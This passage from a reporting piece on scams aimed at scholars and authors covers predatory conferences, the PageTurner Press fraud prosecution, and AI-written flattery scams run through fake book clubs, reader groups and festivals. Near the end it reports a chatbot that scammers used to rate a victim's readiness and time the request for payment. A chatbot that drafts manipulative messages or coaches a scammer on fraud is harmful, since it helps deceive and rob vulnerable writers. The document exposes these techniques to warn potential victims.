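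The nine conferences had about 44 delegates each on average, too few to justify separate venues, but together they could share the hotel, the catering and a staff of five. Once BITcongress had booked the hotel, an extra conference needed little more than a title, a web page and another batch of emails. Even guests who pay nothing can help attract others. Niels had never heard of NeuroTalk, but the Groningen researchers on its programme gave him confidence. BITcongress can also use the names and group photographs from Budapest to sell the next edition.

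The World Academy of Science, Engineering and Technology (WASET), which one warning list calls a predatory publisher, advertises on a far larger scale. *Combatting Predatory Academic Journals and Conferences* (2022), a report by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 national and regional academies, cites a 2018 estimate that WASET organised nearly 50,000 conferences and had revenue of nearly $4.5 million. If the two figures cover the same period, WASET earned about $90 per conference, a small fraction of what one delegate paid at NeuroTalk. Most of those conferences were probably little more than titles on a website.

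IAP found the evidence unclear for the often-repeated claim, dating from 2017, that predatory conferences outnumber genuine ones. In a 2022 opinion piece in Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists, Matthieu Chartier quotes the head of a trade association who puts the number of terrible and sometimes fraudulent conferences in the tens of thousands. Chartier's company sells software to conference organisers and, as he acknowledges, has an interest in the success of the legitimate ones. A count of conference titles would also greatly exaggerate the number of meetings people actually attend.

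### Copied names and meetings that never take place

Lou Peck, a marketing consultant who works with scholarly publishers, found several suspect events while compiling a list of conferences worth sponsoring. Editorial colleagues had recommended some of them. In *How to spot a predatory conference, before it costs more than money*, Peck explains that some predatory conferences are entirely invented, while others are "hijacked", meaning that their websites copy the pages and details of a genuine event. Peck doesn't name any of the events, but retells a case from a 2024 investigation in the journal *Nature*. A medical researcher flew to London for a conference on eye health and found that the other delegates specialised in dentistry, pharmacology and midwifery. The organisers had quietly merged several events, sessions were cancelled, and nobody from the organising company was there.

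ICGAC16's *Warning against a potentially fake/predatory conference with a similar name* comes from the organisers of the sixteenth International Conference on Gravitation, Astrophysics and Cosmology, a series that goes back to 1993. It warns participants about an unrelated "2nd International Conference on Gravitation, Astrophysics and Cosmology", advertised for Paris in April 2026 as ICGAC2026. A similar name does not prove fraud, and the notice says only that the Paris event may be fake. But a physicist in a hurry could easily confuse the two, and a new organiser that uses an established name benefits from the older series' reputation.

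Some conferences never take place. One respondent to an IAP survey described an invitation to a conference in Kathmandu, published in the newsletter of IUCN, the international conservation body. Two colleagues went and found no conference. *In China, some researchers are attending academic conferences that do not exist* (Peng, 2026) reports growing complaints about a "grey industry" that caters to researchers who need publications and attendance at specialist events. Some of these researchers may know what they are paying for, like the authors who knowingly pay predatory journals.

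Sponsors can also be deceived. A company that pays for a stand or a logo expects an audience of specialists, but may get a few dozen people from unrelated fields or none at all. Peck warns that its reputation can suffer too, since screenshots of the logo can circulate long after the company withdraws. Peck gives no example of a sponsor that lost money this way, and supports the warning about reputations mostly with surveys of ordinary consumers, so the size of the damage is uncertain. Some conferences list companies as sponsors without their agreement. *How to Spot a Fake Conference*, a guide from Ex Ordo, which also sells conference software, mentions fake technology conferences that listed Google and unknown medical ones that listed major drug companies.

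Peck's *Conference factories* presents a checker, built with AI tools, that scores a conference out of 100. It gives 50 points for proceedings from an established publisher, 30 for a committee of experts in the field and 20 for a named venue and a real office address, and deducts points for faults such as combining unrelated subjects. Peck reports trying the scoring instructions on two Royal Society of Chemistry events, which scored 93 and 90. Both were genuine, so the trial does not show how many fakes the checker would catch. NeuroTalk would have gained points for its hotel and lost them for its mix of subjects. That penalty could also hurt honest interdisciplinary meetings, a risk that IAP points out.

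### How many researchers have been to one

In the IAP survey of 1,872 researchers in 112 countries, 4% said they had taken part in a predatory conference, 3% unknowingly and 1% knowingly. Another 6% did not know whether they had. Eleven per cent said they had published in a predatory journal, 9% unknowingly and 2% knowingly.

IAP names self-selection as a weakness of its survey. Researchers who don't care about the subject had little reason to answer, so the share who saw predatory practices as a serious or growing problem in their country, over 80%, is probably too high. The 4% could be too high or too low, because someone who had been caught might be especially keen to reply, or too embarrassed. IAP sent out the survey through academies and their networks, and just over half of the respondents were academy members or alumni, who are probably better informed than most researchers. It also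 left "predatory" undefined to avoid leading people, so respondents had to decide for themselves what counted, and Minnaert could have gone to Budapest and truthfully answered no.

IAP nevertheless extrapolated its results to the world's 8.8 million researchers and concluded that more than 1.2 million had used predatory journals or conferences. That figure has every bias of the sample, so it is best read as an illustration.

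The survey found no significant link between career stage and the use of predatory outlets, which is more consistent with the many older speakers in Budapest than with the usual picture of the naive beginner. Engineers and researchers who work across disciplines were more likely to report attending a predatory conference, though only 71 respondents had been to one. *Perceptions on the prevalence and impact of predatory academic journals and conferences* (2022), a journal article about the same survey, reports that 60 out of 64 participants attributed their attendance to a lack of awareness.

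### What attendees say afterwards

Those 71 people told IAP of many of the same regrets as authors in predatory journals, but a higher proportion had something good to say, because they had seen a new place or met new people. Journal authors can suffer for longer. One respondent had 20 to 25 papers in such journals, none of which could count towards promotion, and had once cried in public from shame. A conference leaves less trace on a researcher's record, and IAP suggests that academics may see it as something like a badly chosen package holiday.

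Interviews with people who attended give a harsher account. The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, summarises a 2022 review of 20 publications on predatory conferences, only one of which described the consequences of going. The interviewees found small, overcrowded rooms, a programme that could be a whole day shorter than advertised, and no sign of the famous keynote speakers. The organisers were hard to reach. Some delegates had to book their accommodation through them at double the cost, and some found the organisers using their photographs and personal details as if they belonged to the conference team. Many left early. Little research has followed, and a 2026 article, *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology*, still calls predatory meetings "a scarcely studied phenomenon".

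### Whether AI now writes the material

Peck argues that AI now writes speaker biographies, committee pages, delegates' testimonials and acceptance emails, and that its fluent English lacks the mistakes that used to expose fake conferences. This is plausible, because chatbots write such text well and Strauss (2026), in *Book Festival Scams, Interview Fakes*, describes AI-driven invitations to book festivals. But the evidence for academic conferences is weak, and Peck does not identify any invitation, website or speaker list that anyone has traced to an AI system.

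Peck's examples concern other uses of AI. Researchers at Virginia Tech sent five papers written by ChatGPT to 256 suspected predatory publishers, and 55 accepted or published them, which suggests that those publishers were not reading their submissions. Peck also quotes Ex Ordo's remark that ChatGPT has "multiplied" the problem. In the guide, that remark follows an account of how a physics conference in Atlanta accepted a nonsense paper written with a phone's autocomplete in 2016. A third example, that AI wrote 21% of the peer reviews for a major AI conference, is about a genuine meeting.

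Organisers could also personalise their mail without a large language model, as OMICS did. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices*, a German article, points to PubMed as a ready source of names, paper titles and email addresses. IAP noted in 2022 that organisers could easily build their websites by copying the content of real conferences and the profiles of real researchers. AI could make such copying harder to detect, because a search for a distinctive sentence will not find the original if a chatbot has reworded it.

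Advice to researchers differs on how far to judge a conference by its website. Ex Ordo still tells them to avoid a conference if the language on its website is bizarre, while Peck gives the quality of the website the lowest weight of any criterion. Neither offers figures on how often bad English still reveals a fake conference.

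## PageTurner Press: a call-centre fraud on older authors

PageTurner Press and Media claimed to be a publisher in Chula Vista, California, but the authors who paid it were mostly buying book deals and films that did not exist. More than 800 authors, most of them elderly, lost over $48 million. In May 2026 Michael Cris Traya Sordilla, the businessman behind the company, pleaded guilty in San Diego to conspiring to commit mail and wire fraud and to launder money. The fraud is the largest against authors to reach a criminal court so far. PageTurner opened in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and relied on people making phone calls.

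### Three American companies and a call centre in Cebu

Sordilla founded and ran Innocentrix Philippines, which presented itself as an outsourcing company. GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, places it in Mandaue City, Cebu. His admissions appear in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Defendant Pleads Guilty in $48 Million Nationwide Book Publishing Scam*. He and his partners registered three sham businesses in the United States. PageTurner, a supposed publisher, started in September 2017. The Metro Films, a supposed film company in Los Angeles, started in April 2022, and WP Lighthouse, a second supposed publisher, opened in Indiana in July 2024. Writer Beware's *Karma's a Bitch* (2025), a running log of the case, describes WP Lighthouse as the name Sordilla adopted when PageTurner ran into trouble. Dozens of sales staff in the Philippines called American writers and posed as literary agents.

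FBI agent Jessica Hefron set out the evidence in a sworn statement, *Complaint for Violation of Title 18, U.S.C., Sec. 1349* (2024). PageTurner had created more than 200 email addresses on its own domain but reported no wages to California from 2017 to 2023. Its phone numbers had the San Diego area code, and its official address matched a shop where it rented a mailbox. In the company's email accounts, Hefron found a list that paired Innocentrix employees with their aliases, such as "Danny Evans" and "Ray Ross". The defendants later gave the court an agreement between the two companies in which the stated purpose of the American-sounding names was "to prevent discrimination and biases".

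In February 2023, PageTurner representatives visited the San Diego office of the Better Business Bureau and paid for accreditation. An employee there later identified Sordilla from a photograph as the man who had introduced himself under a relative's name. The visitors took pictures in the office for social media, and PageTurner's website soon displayed the bureau's logo. An author who looked the company up that summer would have found an accredited Californian business.

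PageTurner was one of many such operations. According to Writer Beware, a large group of firms in the Philippines sells publishing packages, marketing and fake representation to writers in North America and Britain. Many of the people involved, it says, started as sales representatives for Author Solutions, an American company that sells self-publishing services. Bryan Navales Tarosa, the vice president of Innocentrix, was one of them. People who have sold publishing packages by phone already know how to praise a book and propose another service. Writer Beware guesses that these firms together take tens of millions of dollars a year. Most change their names often to escape bad reviews, but PageTurner, which drew its first complaints in 2018, kept its original name until the arrests.

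### From a small package to a film deal

The first contact was an unexpected call or email from an "agent" who praised the author's book. Bloomberg Law's *‘Author Services’ Firm Allegedly Scammed Writers for $44 Million* (2025) begins with Kevin Dettler, a South Dakota farmer who had often been told to write down his hunting stories. Dettler knows he should not have taken the call, but he was flattered.

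The first fee was often modest and paid for what sounded like an ordinary publishing service. One man paid $699 to "rebrand" his book, and a woman paid $1,700 for "book insurance". The agent then said that a publisher, studio or streaming service had selected the book, and forwarded a letter with the company's logo. One letter set a budget of $150,000 an episode for a television series and offered at least $500,000 for the rights. But first the author had to pay for a screenplay or advertising, or cover a transaction fee or the tax on the promised money. Hefron's team interviewed representatives of three publishers and three studios, who confirmed that the documents were fake and that their companies had no business with PageTurner.

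One of the nine victims Hefron describes, a man in his late sixties, made these payments between 2021 and 2022:

| What he paid for | Amount | What he received |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook to attract publishers | $11,000 | The audiobook |
| "Hollywood treatment" and a pitch to producers | $14,000 | Nothing |
| Screenplay | $85,995 | A poorly written six-page summary |
| Fees for a streaming series | $120,000 | Nothing |
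| Publicists, described as the "final requirement" | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Part of the cost of three newspaper advertisements | $56,700 | Nothing |

These payments come to $487,695, and a magazine advertisement brought the total to more than $490,000. The amount he expected to receive also rose, from $500,000 to more than $1 million and then to $5.4 million. By the time he paid for the publicists, he had spent over $230,000, but their fee was less than 4% of the supposed price of his film rights. An author who compared each bill with the payout he expected, rather than with what he had already spent, could keep finding the next payment sensible.

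In September 2021 the man told PageTurner to stop contacting him. Two months later "Mark Alvarez", a director at Metro Films, emailed him with an offer. He asked PageTurner's "Ray Ross" whether it was genuine, and Ross vouched for it. A relative of Sordilla's had registered the Metro Films web domain that same month with a PageTurner email address, so both companies belonged to the same people. The man later travelled to Chula Vista to hand over the $200,000 in person. A secretary turned him away, Ross said that Covid prevented a meeting, and he left the cheque at a parcel shop.

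PageTurner deliberately had different people call the same author. In an email about an 89-year-old author, an employee asked "Boss Mike" to approve another sale because it would "allow the author to hear another voice". One victim learned that his first agent had died, and the agent's successor then asked him for $25,000 to guarantee contracts with publishers and producers. Another victim had already lost money to several other companies when one of the scammers admitted that the victim had probably been defrauded and recommended PageTurner as a real publisher. The victim then wired PageTurner $77,500.

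Non-disclosure agreements kept victims quiet and could be used to demand more money from them. A woman in her seventies was told that she owed a $400,000 penalty for breaking a studio agreement she could not remember signing. She paid more than $340,000 and believed that her agent had sold his house to help her. A man in Indiana, who took out a second mortgage and cashed in a life insurance policy, was reluctant to describe the deal even to investigators because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. An 85-year-old Californian paid over $614,000, hoping to sell the rights to his book for $600,000.

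Four of the nine uncovered the fraud when they, or in one case a daughter, contacted the real publisher or studio. Asking PageTurner was useless, and email addresses could mislead. One offer came from an address that contained a well-known publisher's name but ended in ".com.co".

Poor English did not always give the fraud away. A message to the 89-year-old, supposedly from an American producers' association, described his agent as "the Lady behind the beautiful looks". He had been reluctant from the start but still lost about $88,000. Other recipients may have read such sentences and stopped responding, and they would not appear in the FBI's files.

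PageTurner had 893 known victims over seven years, or about 120 a year. If the call centre had only 24 sales staff, the minimum for "dozens", each found about five paying authors a year, so PageTurner made its money by selling to the same people repeatedly. It probably contacted many more authors, since an email from August 2020 gives one author the record number 5547. A chatbot can now write the admiring first email, but PageTurner needed most of its labour to keep each victim believing for months or years afterwards.

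### Why the average loss misleads

The losses in Sordilla's plea agreement total $48,719,156.38, an average of about $54,600 across 893 victims. Individual losses range from $150 to $1,547,989.85, and most are four- or five-figure sums, according to Writer Beware, which read the list attached to the agreement. Three people lost more than $1 million each, and together they account for at least 7% of the total.

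Most of the writers who contacted Writer Beware had lost sums in the low to middle four figures. If, for illustration, 600 of the 893 lost $5,000 each, the other 293 would have lost about $156,000 each on average, and hardly anyone would have lost close to the overall average of $54,600. That average is far from the losses of both the many people who bought one or two worthless packages and the few who lost their savings.

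The losses in the best-known cases are far from typical. The Authors Guild's *FBI Arrests Individuals Behind PageTurner Scam* describes an elderly author who lost $800,000 because a supposed agent convinced him that Basic Books, an American publisher, wanted his manuscript. The nine people in Hefron's statement lost $1.9 million, an average of about $212,000 each. The average is presumably this high because investigators chose the worst and best-documented cases.

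The total is probably too low. In January 2025 prosecutors cited more than 800 victims and $44 million, and both figures grew as the FBI went through the bank records. In 2026 writers were still asking Writer Beware how to join the list, including one who had not known there was a case.

### The prosecution

The FBI began investigating in May 2022 after complaints from authors. According to Publishers Weekly, the Authors Guild issued an alert in April 2023 and passed on the reports that followed. In January 2024 a judge approved searches of the group's Google accounts, which contained about 50 recorded sales calls and an agent's request from September 2023 to forgive the last $425 of one author's bill. The agent said the man could pay no more and added, "I just squeezed out the money from him". According to Hefron, Tarosa approved the discount the same day.

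Sordilla and Tarosa flew to Los Angeles in late November 2024. If they had stayed in Cebu, American prosecutors would have had to seek their extradition. The FBI arrested both on 9 December and, three days later, arrested Gemma Traya Austin of Chula Vista, Sordilla's aunt and PageTurner's registered agent in California. The FBI alleges that Austin laundered more than $44 million and kept about $8.8 million as a fee. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the charges in January 2025 in *Three Indicted and Internet Domain Seized*.

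Sordilla's lawyer and spokesman in the Philippines, Oliver Baclay, at first rejected any criminal liability, the Philippine news site mytv.ph reported in April 2025. Other Philippine outlets quoted him as blaming sales agents who had acted without authority. In May he disputed the $44 million figure. According to mytv.ph, the defence put the total at just over $2 million, of which $1.6 million was for completed services and $140,000 had been refunded. That total was implausible, since bank records and interviews showed that nine victims alone had paid $1.9 million.

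In November 2025 Sordilla and Tarosa asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Innocentrix was only a contractor to PageTurner and that its contracts required any litigation against it to take place in the Philippines. The court refused in December, and a new indictment that month added a fourth defendant, Micheal Glenn Austin of Chula Vista. All four pleaded not guilty.

Sordilla then changed his plea and signed an agreement on 16 April 2026. He admitted directing others to launder at least $42 million and receiving $2,725,951 himself, which he agreed to forfeit. He also accepted an order to repay the victims in full. The two charges each carry up to 20 years in prison, but the recommended sentence in the agreement is 33 months.

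The court moved sentencing from 24 July 2026 to 4 September. It is unclear whether the judge passed sentence that day. The other three, who are presumed innocent, were still awaiting trial in the summer, with a hearing due on 7 August. Tarosa and Gemma Austin were in custody, and Micheal Austin was free on bail.

A 33-month term counted from Sordilla's arrest would be nearly over. It would end in September 2027, but federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence, so he could leave prison around April 2027.

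### Whether the victims will get their money back

The U.S. Attorney in San Diego, Adam Gordon, said that the plea "delivers justice for victims". Trent Bertrand, a retired economics professor, strongly disagrees. A close friend and colleague of his died "with a broken spirit" after realising that PageTurner had defrauded him. In *Can a Flawed US Legal System Discourage Fraud?*, a guest post for Writer Beware, Bertrand argues that plea bargains suit the lawyers who negotiate them. The prosecutor gets a conviction without the cost and risk of a trial, and the defence lawyer gets a short sentence. The victims get an order requiring the offender to repay them, but he has little reason to obey it if most of the money is abroad and he will soon be free to go there.

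Bertrand wants the judge to impose about 30 years and allow parole on roughly the recommended schedule if Sordilla pays a substantial part of the debt, perhaps $30 million. That would be a powerful incentive, but a federal judge can't offer it, because Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed after October 1987. A judge could reject the recommendation and impose a longer term. Postponing sentencing and taking account of what Sordilla had repaid by then would come closer to what Bertrand wants.

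Sentences in other cases support the complaint that 33 months is lenient. MyNewsLA's *SoCal Man Sentenced to Federal Prison for Financial Fraud Scheme* (2026) reports a sentence of seven and a half years, and an order to repay $10.5 million, for a $10 million fraud on elderly people. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Florida Man Sentenced To 73 Months In Prison For Nationwide Mass-Mailing Scam* reports that a man convicted at trial in New York received just over six years for taking nearly $9 million from small businesses. Sordilla's victims lost about five times as much as the victims in either case. Two cases can't establish a norm, though, and part of any discount is given for avoiding a trial that would involve hundreds of victims and a huge number of documents. His plea may also encourage the other defendants to settle.

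The government has seized more than $6 million from accounts linked to PageTurner and WP Lighthouse, and Sordilla has agreed to forfeit his $2.7 million. Bertrand calls the $2.7 million a fine, but it is a forfeiture, and the Justice Department can pass forfeited money on to victims. If it passed on all this money, victims would recover 12 to 18 cents for each dollar lost, or $600 to $900 on a loss of $5,000. The range depends on whether the $2.7 million is part of the sum already seized. Further convictions might add two properties, two luxury cars and more than $150,000 in cash and bank accounts.

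The rest will be much harder to recover. Even if Gemma Austin received the alleged $8.8 million, some $30 million of the laundered money went elsewhere, part of it presumably on wages and part into the accounts since seized. The plea agreement requires Sordilla to disclose everything he has owned or transferred since the fraud began, which should help investigators trace the money. A restitution order lasts for at least 20 years after release from prison, but an American court has little power over someone living in Cebu. A Philippine court froze bank accounts belonging to Innocentrix and Sordilla in August 2025, but only for 20 days, and it is unclear whether the freeze was extended. Writer Beware expects any payments to arrive in instalments, as in similar cases.

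By the summer of 2026 neither the prosecutors nor Writer Beware had reported any payment under the order. The only substantial refund on record came much earlier and was unrelated to the prosecution. In 2021 a man who had paid PageTurner at least $80,800 hired a lawyer and sued Innocentrix in the Philippines. A streaming service whose name PageTurner had used sent the company a formal demand to stop, and eight days later the man had $65,000, about 80% of his money. This fits Bertrand's argument about incentives. PageTurner was still trading and had a lot to lose from a public lawsuit, so a refund was cheap by comparison. In its letter, the service noted that PageTurner tended to offer such settlements to authors who confronted it, in return for a promise to make no further claim.

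Few victims can afford a foreign lawsuit, and winning a case at home does not guarantee payment. Strauss's *Love v. Wiley Book Writers* (2026) presents the children's author Raymond Love, who sued another publishing scam and won, as a rare exception. In February 2025 Writer Beware began hearing about calls from a "U.S. Literary Law Firm" that offered to represent PageTurner's victims for $1,200 and to republish their books as a bonus. The firm had no website, and Writer Beware found no evidence that it existed.

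## AI-written praise: the book club, review and festival offers

In June 2025, six months after the FBI arrested PageTurner's owner, writers began telling Writer Beware about a new kind of email. The senders used Gmail addresses, claimed to be publicity experts, and praised each recipient's book in enough detail to suggest they had read it. By early August, reports were arriving several times a day. Within a year the same praise was coming from supposed book clubs, reviewers, famous novelists and festival directors, and Strauss called the wave the most prolific and aggressive she had ever recorded.

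PageTurner's sales staff worked by phone and kept some victims paying for years. The new senders work almost entirely in writing, most of it generated by a large language model. They usually ask for hundreds of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands.

### How the offers changed

The first emails offered marketing. Writer Beware's *Return of the Nigerian Prince* gives the example of "Amanda Reynolds", a self-described book marketing consultant who offered Amazon advertising, social media posts and a redesigned website in packages costing up to $1,960. Most offers were under $1,000, and one sender asked $25 for up to 50 Amazon reviews.

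Dozens of writers had reported these emails by August 2025. Five had reached the payment stage, and two of them had paid. In both cases the "publicist" then asked for access to the writer's account on KDP, Amazon's self-publishing service. Amazon soon warned one of the two that someone in Nigeria was trying to change the phone number on the account. The other saw no sign of an advertising campaign and asked for a refund, but the freelancer who took the payment had already withdrawn it. Strauss wondered whether the real aim was to take over the accounts, but she had only these two cases as evidence.

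Tipped-reader offers followed in August. The sender promises reviews from a private "reader community", and the author pays a tip for each reader. Writer Beware's *Return of the Nigerian Prince Redux* puts the tip at $20 to $30 and the minimum order at 30 to 50 readers, so the cheapest deal costs $600. One such sender, "Taylisse Veloriah", wrote to Strauss, lamenting that one of Strauss's fantasy novels had only 28 reviews. Strauss replied, posing as an eager beginner. The community had 4,000 members in the first email and 2,000 in the second. When she agreed to 30 readers at $25 each, a contract for $750 arrived within minutes from a freelancer in Lekki, Nigeria. She asked why a readers' group would have its payment manager there, and the next reply was in much worse English, presumably because the sender had not run it through a chatbot.

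By the middle of September a third version had appeared, and nearly two dozen writers had reported it within two weeks. The sender claimed to run a book club that wanted to feature the author's book. Some of the clubs, such as the "Crazy Old Bat Society Book Club", seem never to have existed. Others were real groups on Meetup, a site for organising local gatherings, and their organisers didn't know that anyone was using the groups' names. The author had to pay a "spotlight fee" or "participation fee" of $55 to $350, though real book clubs don't charge the authors they invite.

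Senders then began to describe the fee as payment for other things, such as a new cover design or, in one case, snacks. In March 2026 someone posing as "Robert", the organiser of a real London dining and reading club, told the novelist Jak Bazino that the club's "production team" would need $395 to prepare banners. In *Inside a Nigerian-Run Book Club Scam Targeting Indie Authors*, Bazino (2026), who had worked in advertising, describes offering to make the banners for free and receiving several paragraphs of jargon about why that would not be acceptable. The production specialist shared a name with a character in a series of fantasy novels. A sample banner advertised an event for a school book on climate change, but the book's real author remembered no such event.

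These impersonations also harm businesses. Bookishly, a British seller of book subscriptions, published a statement titled *We Do Not Charge Authors to Be Featured*, and its owner, Louise Verity, had to explain that most of the authors it works with died long ago.

Academics receive the same invitations. University of Michigan's *Book Club Scams* and UC Press' *Increase in Scams Targeting Authors* both warn authors about them. In *Book Club Invitations*, a thread on a mailing list for scholars of India, Vajpeyi (2026) replied to James Fitzgerald, a colleague who had received several. He was struck by how nuanced an account of his work one of them gave. A publisher's online description of a monograph gives a chatbot as much material as a description of a novel does.

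### Inside a fake reader group

Many authors doubted that these communities existed, so some senders built one to show them. In *Book Club Scams Are a Warning of Emerging AI Super-Scams*, the science fiction writer Jason Sanford describes visiting Supper Books in September 2025 on Discord, a chat platform where anyone can set up a private server. "Melissa W. Speier" had praised his new novella and then invited him, saying the group had 2,000 readers.

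Sanford found just over a dozen "community leaders" on a server less than a month old. They welcomed him at once, several posting at the same moment, and asked what had inspired his writing. The organisers said that the other readers were elsewhere and that this channel was for meeting authors, but Sanford noticed that it was the "general" channel Discord creates by default. The leaders used full names and portrait photographs, which is unusual on Discord, and AI-image detection software rated the photographs as probably artificial. Such software makes mistakes, so the experience of another guest, the environmental writer David Sobel, is better evidence. The organiser had told Sobel that the readers were enthusiastic about his book, but he found that none of them knew anything about it.

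The leaders pressed Sanford to order 40 reviews at $20 each. After he agreed, they removed him from the server, and a freelancer sent him a contract. He said he couldn't open it and asked to pay by bank transfer. "Speier" then sent details of an account at the American bank Wells Fargo in a different name.

After Sanford revealed that he was investigating, "Speier" offered him three authors as references. One was Elena Ferrante, the Italian novelist who has kept her identity secret for decades. Ferrante's publisher, Europa Editions, confirmed that the address given for her was fake and that she had never vouched for any book club. Sanford wrote to the address anyway, and the reply praised his writing and recommended the service.

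Sanford could not tell whether chatbots ran the accounts or a couple of people switched between them and pasted in AI text. He believed that only the organiser's and visiting authors' accounts belonged to real people, and he predicted that scammers would soon fill such groups with thousands of convincing bots. Writer Beware's *Army of Bots* raised similar concerns that autumn and showed messages from a second group, whose members promised an author a "50-reviewer push". The author's book had five reviews on Amazon.

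The prediction has not come true in this trade so far. In July 2026 Strauss reported that the Discord groups seemed to have died away and that she rarely saw a tipped-reader email any more. She guessed that a fake group was more trouble to run than a fake website or a borrowed club name. The groups also let authors question several supposed readers at once, which an email doesn't allow.

### Famous authors, festivals and interviews

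In another version, the flattery comes from someone posing as a well-known novelist who wants to talk about writing. Strauss first reported this in September 2024, when it happened mostly on social media, and she now suspects it was an early trial of the later wave. Writer Beware's *If a Famous Author Calls, Hang Up* describes how the chat leads to a request for payment. The "author" recommends a literary agent, using a real agent's name and a false address. The "agent" claims to love the manuscript but wants an expert to polish it first. Strauss sent one of her old manuscripts to one such expert, "Charlotte Sarah", who asked for $790. The famous author, the agent and the expert are probably the same person.

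In a shorter version of the scam, the impersonated author refers the writer directly to a marketer. Someone posing as Pat Barker, the Booker Prize-winning English novelist, recommended "Amelia Harrington", who was willing to start with a budget of about $75. One writer who hired Harrington spent over £2,000 and received a video trailer, social media posts and mass emails. But the new followers were mostly fake or inactive, the emails went to people with no interest in the book, and the writer eventually deleted the social media accounts.

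In *Scammed By A “Fellow Author?”*, the American writer Marsh Rose describes a similar approach from someone posing as the Norwegian novelist Per Petterson. Rose reported it to Petterson's publisher, Penguin Random House, which by then had a fraud department that advised people to report and block the address.

The festival invitations that Strauss described in May 2026 are harder to dismiss, because real festivals do write to authors directly. An American novelist received one from the "director" of the Ballyscullion Park Book Festival, a real event in Northern Ireland. The novelist asked how to attend from the United States and was told that a "trusted representative" could present the book instead. A place cost up to $500, or $650 and more for an "ultra-special" one. When the novelist could not afford that, the price dropped to $175. Chesler's *scammed yes moi* describes a similar impersonation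 of Harrogate, an English town known for its literary festivals, using a Gmail address that scrambled the supposed sender's name.

Interview invitations follow the same pattern. A journalist who writes about organised crime in South Africa published a book on 17 August 2026 and was invited the next day to appear on an online platform (Daily Maverick, 2026). When the journalist asked how long the platform had existed and what it charged, the reply gave only the prices: $99 for a basic package and $305 for one with a media tour. The platform's website seemed to be only a couple of months old, but the journalist could not prove that it was a fraud, and charging for an interview is not fraudulent in itself. The Authors Guild's *Scam Alert*, updated the same month, also warned of approaches that appeared to come from famous television hosts.

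By then the senders were also posing as film producers, editors at large publishing houses and organisers of "reading challenges", and had begun writing to German authors in German. Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* notes that earlier schemes run from the Philippines and South Asia had worked only in English. A call centre needs German speakers to sell to Germans, but a chatbot lets senders write in German without knowing the language.

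### How one email is made

In September 2026 Strauss published two emails whose senders had accidentally shown how they work. The first, sent that month in the name of Rakia Clark, a real editor at HarperCollins, gave the title of the author's novel but had four bracketed placeholders where it should have mentioned the book's themes, characters and genre. One placeholder asked for a "standout aspect of the book". The letter also introduced the editor as "rakiaclarkharpercollins". Strauss (2026), in *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built*, infers that a chatbot supplies the missing phrases from what it finds about the author online.

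The letter is a form letter with gaps for a few remarks about the book, and the rest of the text would fit any novel. With the gaps filled in, it looks to the author like a letter about their own book. Authors can test such praise by crossing out every sentence that could apply to another book and checking whether the rest contains anything that is not in the publisher's description.

The praise usually doesn't come from reading the book. One blog reader noticed that it never mentions supporting characters if the book's description leaves them out. Another had written a slightly different description for BookLife, a Publishers Weekly site for self-published authors, and received emails that repeated details found only in that version. The second account is only one person's report, but it is more specific than most complaints about where the senders get their information.

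OMICS's templates had room only for a name and a topic, but a chatbot can add a fluent sentence about grief or family loyalty. Chatbots still make mistakes. One "book club" wrote to an American author in perfect English, asking to feature the German translation of the author's 1984 parody of *Dune*, long out of print. Kevin Chapman (2025) reports in *Authors Beware* that a Florida club invited him without saying which of his books it wanted.

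No one seems to read the details in these emails before sending them. The tipped-reader email to Strauss listed co-founding a watchdog against scams among her achievements. *The Lucrative World of Literary Scams* (Stevens, 2026) introduces an essay by Snigdha Poonam, who received an invitation from a fake book club after ten years of reporting on international fraud. Poonam remarks that people who had read her work would have stayed away from her.

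The second slip came after an author had replied. In May 2026 someone calling himself Alex pasted a chatbot's entire answer into an email instead of only the part meant for the author. The answer began with an assessment that classified the author as "Warm / Cooperatively Engaged", placed the conversation in its third phase, and advised against including a payment link yet. The draft reply followed, in what the chatbot described as a highly professional tone.

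Strauss had often heard from authors who were confused because the first few emails never mentioned money. The slip shows that at least one sender left the price out on purpose, with a chatbot advising on the timing. PageTurner needed experienced sales staff to judge when a victim was ready for the next bill. The slip suggests that a chatbot can now do some of that work for someone who has never sold anything, although one email can't show how many senders use it that way or whether its advice is any good.

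Both slips also suggest that a person was still copying and pasting text, since a program would be less likely to fill in the title and leave all the other gaps. The same mistake had turned up a year earlier in an email from a fake Stephen King, which still had "[Book]" where the title belonged. Strauss has told readers that they are dealing with automated processes, however, and some senders may have automated the whole job.

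### From the first reply to the payment

The first email often ends with an easy question, such as how the author finds readers. Answering it starts an exchange that can last for weeks. One author showed Strauss a thread of more than twenty emails, in which the sender answered every question, adjusted the offer and thanked the author for being honest about their doubts. Before chatbots, few scammers could have justified spending that much time to make a few hundred dollars.

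Asking for references seldom helps, because the sender controls the addresses. The fantasy writer T. Kingfisher confirmed that the Crazy Old Bat Society had used her name with a false address, and a glowing review came from that address. When a supposed book club in Atlanta named an author as a reference, one of the blog's readers wrote both to the address the club supplied and to the one on the author's own website. The real author answered that she had nothing to do with the club. A few days later, someone replied from the address the club had supplied, saying that the small fee was absolutely worth it.

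Some senders deny that there is a fee, then tell the author that something is missing. Mark Leach, an American novelist, asked one "book club" whether it was a scam. The sender replied that it was not and that any contribution was voluntary. But the sender also said the club needed several items from him, including a trailer and an "Author Codex Banner", which Strauss had never heard of, and could recommend a designer.

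When the sender asks for money, the payment goes to someone else, whom the sender calls an assistant, a manager or a payment processor. In 2025 this was often a freelancer on Upwork or Fiverr, sites where people sell services. By May 2026 most senders preferred bank transfers, payment apps or PayPal's friends-and-family option, which are very hard or impossible to reverse, unlike credit card payments. One author reversed a $350 payment made through Upwork, and the sender replied with a long message about broken trust and threatened to report the author to a "professional network" of marketers.

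| Offer | Price asked | Payments that authors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | $25 to $1,960 | $350, later reversed; $478, including some reviews |
| Tipped readers | $20 to $30 each, at least 30 readers | None identified |
| Book club | $55 to $395 | £120, for reviews on Goodreads |
| Referral from a famous author | $75 to $790 | $800; more than £2,000 |
| Festival | $175 to $650 or more | None identified |
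| Interview | $99 to $305 | None identified |

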